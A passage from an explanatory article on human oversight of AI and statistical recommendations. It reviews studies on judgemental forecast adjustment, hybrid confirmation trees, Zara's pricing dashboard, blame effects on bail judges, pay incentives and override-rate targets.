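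These methods work less well for events without precedent. Software can estimate the effect of a promotion from 30 earlier ones, but someone has to guess the effect of a competitor's sudden bankruptcy. In Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, Nigel Harvey says an adjustment is more likely to succeed if more than one person estimates its size. Since these events are rare, asking two people would take little extra work.

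### Collecting the human judgement first

The AI's answer can't influence people who commit to their own before seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule called the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's advice.

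The researchers compared this rule with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The rule was more accurate in every dataset, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. However, the researchers only simulated the rule, by pairing answers people had given on their own, and real tie-breakers may behave differently when they know there is a dispute.

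The difference comes from the roughly one-third of cases where the first person and the AI disagree. Berger and colleagues' averages imply the following results per 1,000 cases.

| How the disagreement is settled | Right answers when only the AI was right (210 cases) | Right answers when only the first person was right (130 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person sees the advice and decides | 71 | 104 | 175 |
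| Second person breaks the tie | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| AI's answer always stands | 210 | 0 | 210 |

People who saw the advice usually kept their own answer, even when the AI was right. The tie-breakers sided with the AI much more often, which helped because the AI was right in most disagreements. But the last row shows that accepting every recommendation would have done just as well. On average, the tree avoided the losses from poor overrides but added no value of its own. It did worse than the AI alone in some datasets and better in others.

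In theory, it should have done better. If everyone's errors were independent, with people right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_A$, the tree would beat the AI alone when

$$\left(\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}\right)^2 > \frac{p_A}{1-p_A}.$$

If errors were independent, two people who are each right 75% of the time would improve on any AI that is less than 90% accurate. In the pooled data, the AI was right 77% of the time and people about 69%, so the tree should have gained about 3.5 points over the AI. There was no gain because the errors were not independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the first only 47% of the time, presumably because many of these cases were hard for people too.

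In the heart-sound trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better. This is compatible with the tree's result, because those physicians then saw the AI's answer and made the final decision themselves, whereas the tree gives disputed cases to someone else. In at least two of the ten datasets, people also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and the tree did better than they did. So the benefit seems to come from the rule for settling disagreements, and asking for an early answer may achieve little without such a rule.

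However, the tree would have been a poor choice for that trial. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people who had seen the advice. If an AI is wrong on every case, as it was in the trial's last block, the tree gives the right answer only when both people are right. Two people who are each right 80% of the time would both be right in 64% of cases if their errors were independent. But recording separate answers can also help reveal that an AI is failing. Most of the physicians didn't notice that the AI had become unreliable, though a log of their first answers would have shown them disagreeing with it more and more often.

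The tree's main drawback is that it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so it used more human labour in the comparison than the usual arrangement did. An organisation can get the most from that labour by having its best people break ties. For the weakest third of first judges, the tree was 17 points more accurate than AI advice when a strong performer broke the ties, and 1 point less accurate when a weak one did.

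When forecasts are numerical, nobody has to choose between the human and statistical ones. Harvey, writing in Foresight, recommends taking a simple average of the two. The average is hard to distort by accident, but it gives the human forecast the same weight whether it rests on a hunch or on news of a large order.

### Required reasons and feedback

It is unclear whether requiring a reason for an override improves decisions. None of the four companies recorded reasons effectively, so the forecasting evidence can't show what effect good records would have.

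Fildes and Goodwin recommend reviewing large errors to find their causes and improve the process, without blaming anyone. They also suggest software that shows planners how similar promotions turned out in the past. This makes the reason for an override more useful when the planner is deciding, since someone who types "promotion" could immediately see that the last five raised sales by 10% to 20%.

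If only overrides require a reason, busy staff will find it easier to accept the AI's recommendation. An organisation can reduce this problem by also asking for reasons for a random 5% of acceptances. In the earlier example with 80 overrides and 920 acceptances, staff would give 46 reasons for acceptances in addition to the 80 for overrides.

Feedback can fail if people don't know how to interpret it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied managers at the fashion retailer Zara, who set clearance prices with the help of a system designed to maximise revenue. A pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But in the 2010 winter sales, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed only 61.0% of the system's recommendations, and franchise managers followed 46.4%. Managers often cut prices that the system had recommended keeping.

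The people setting prices earned more when revenue rose, so their incentives matched the system's objective. But before the system was introduced, they had cut prices when they expected leftover stock, and the new screen still showed how long the stock would last. The longer that time, the more likely they were to override the system.

In 2011 Zara began to show clearance revenue on the screen as a share of the stock's original value, which had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations. In 2012 Zara added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' agreement with the recommendations rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. A figure such as 43 probably meant little to franchise managers until they could compare it with the previous year's figure of 47.

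Zara changed every manager's screen at once, so this was not a randomised trial, and something else may have affected the franchises in 2012. Agreement with the recommendations rose by 15.3 points among the managers who had previously agreed least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had agreed most. Some of this is probably chance, because unusually low or high figures tend to move towards the average. Revenue performance also improved between 2010 and 2013, but the study can't show how much of this came from the new screen.

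### Blame and pay

A recommendation can change decisions without giving people any new information about the case. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail judges in Kentucky who could already see a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, a new policy began recommending against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. For cases close to the high-risk threshold, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all, although judges could have learned little about them from the score.

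Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if things go wrong. The results fit that account, though some judges may have treated the recommendation as an instruction. The study doesn't show whether the decisions improved.

A simple calculation shows how blame can suppress good overrides. Suppose a reviewer takes the full blame for a harmful override but only a fraction $b$ of the blame for a missed error. To minimise the expected blame, the reviewer should override only if the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds

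$$\frac{1}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is one third, the threshold is 75%, well above the 50% that suits an organisation for which both mistakes are equally bad. Managers can narrow this gap by examining missed errors as closely as harmful overrides. If they want an independent judgement, they could show reviewers the prediction without recommending an action, but reviewers may then apply different thresholds to similar cases.

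Pay has a direct but limited effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, choosing questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In three of their five experiments, with 2,508 people in total, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

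| With AI advice available | Right answers, no payment | Right answers, with payment |
|---|---|---|
| First payment experiment | 10% | 17% |
| Second, with reminders of the payment | 11% | 16% |
| Third, with advice shown automatically | 7% | 14% |

In the two experiments where people had to ask for advice, payment made them ask less often, but even with payment they did much worse than people without the AI, who were right 27% to 33% of the time. The sums were small, and larger ones might work better. Because the AI was nearly always wrong, the experiments can't show whether payment helps people tell good advice from bad. It may just make them more suspicious of all advice, which would be harmful with an AI that is usually right.

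The third payment experiment is also a warning for organisations that rely on reviewers to halt doubtful cases. Without payment, people declined to answer 35% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 1% when the AI's answer was already on the screen. Payment raised that 1% to 7%. The participants were online volunteers answering trivia, but reviewers may also make little use of a button that sends a case to a specialist if a confident AI answer appears beside it.

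*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing incentives for studies of human-AI decisions, suggests discouraging blind reliance by rewarding accuracy when the AI is wrong. If a workplace used only this bonus, someone doing a yes-or-no task could earn the maximum by rejecting every recommendation. Paying for value added would be safer, and measuring it for a whole team over several months would reduce the role of luck.

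### Why a target for the override rate backfires

Setting a target for the override rate can lead staff to make harmful overrides. Managers may still be drawn to a target because they can measure the rate immediately, while outcomes take longer. Suppose managers in the 1,000-case example decide that 8% is too low to count as real oversight and ask for 10%, which requires 20 more overrides. Only 7% of the recommendations staff had accepted were wrong, so if they choose the extra cases at random, they will make one or two corrections and 18 or 19 harmful overrides.

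A target of 4% would require staff to drop half of their overrides. They would probably start with those that take the most effort to justify, and some of these may rest on the best information.

Even a measure of correct decisions can improve just because people agree with the AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether people used an AI's advice better when they also saw separate advice for each type of input, explanations, or both. The share of cases in which they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% with neither feature to 66.9% with both. But for each percentage point increase in the share of right advice they followed, the share of wrong advice they rejected fell by about 0.88 points, so they had mostly become more willing to agree. Accepting all the AI's advice would have scored 75%, because that is how often the AI was right.

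The override rate is still useful as an alarm. If it jumps from 8% to 16% in a week, the model, the cases or the staff have probably changed, and someone should look at the outcomes. Managers should not tell staff what rate they hope to see.
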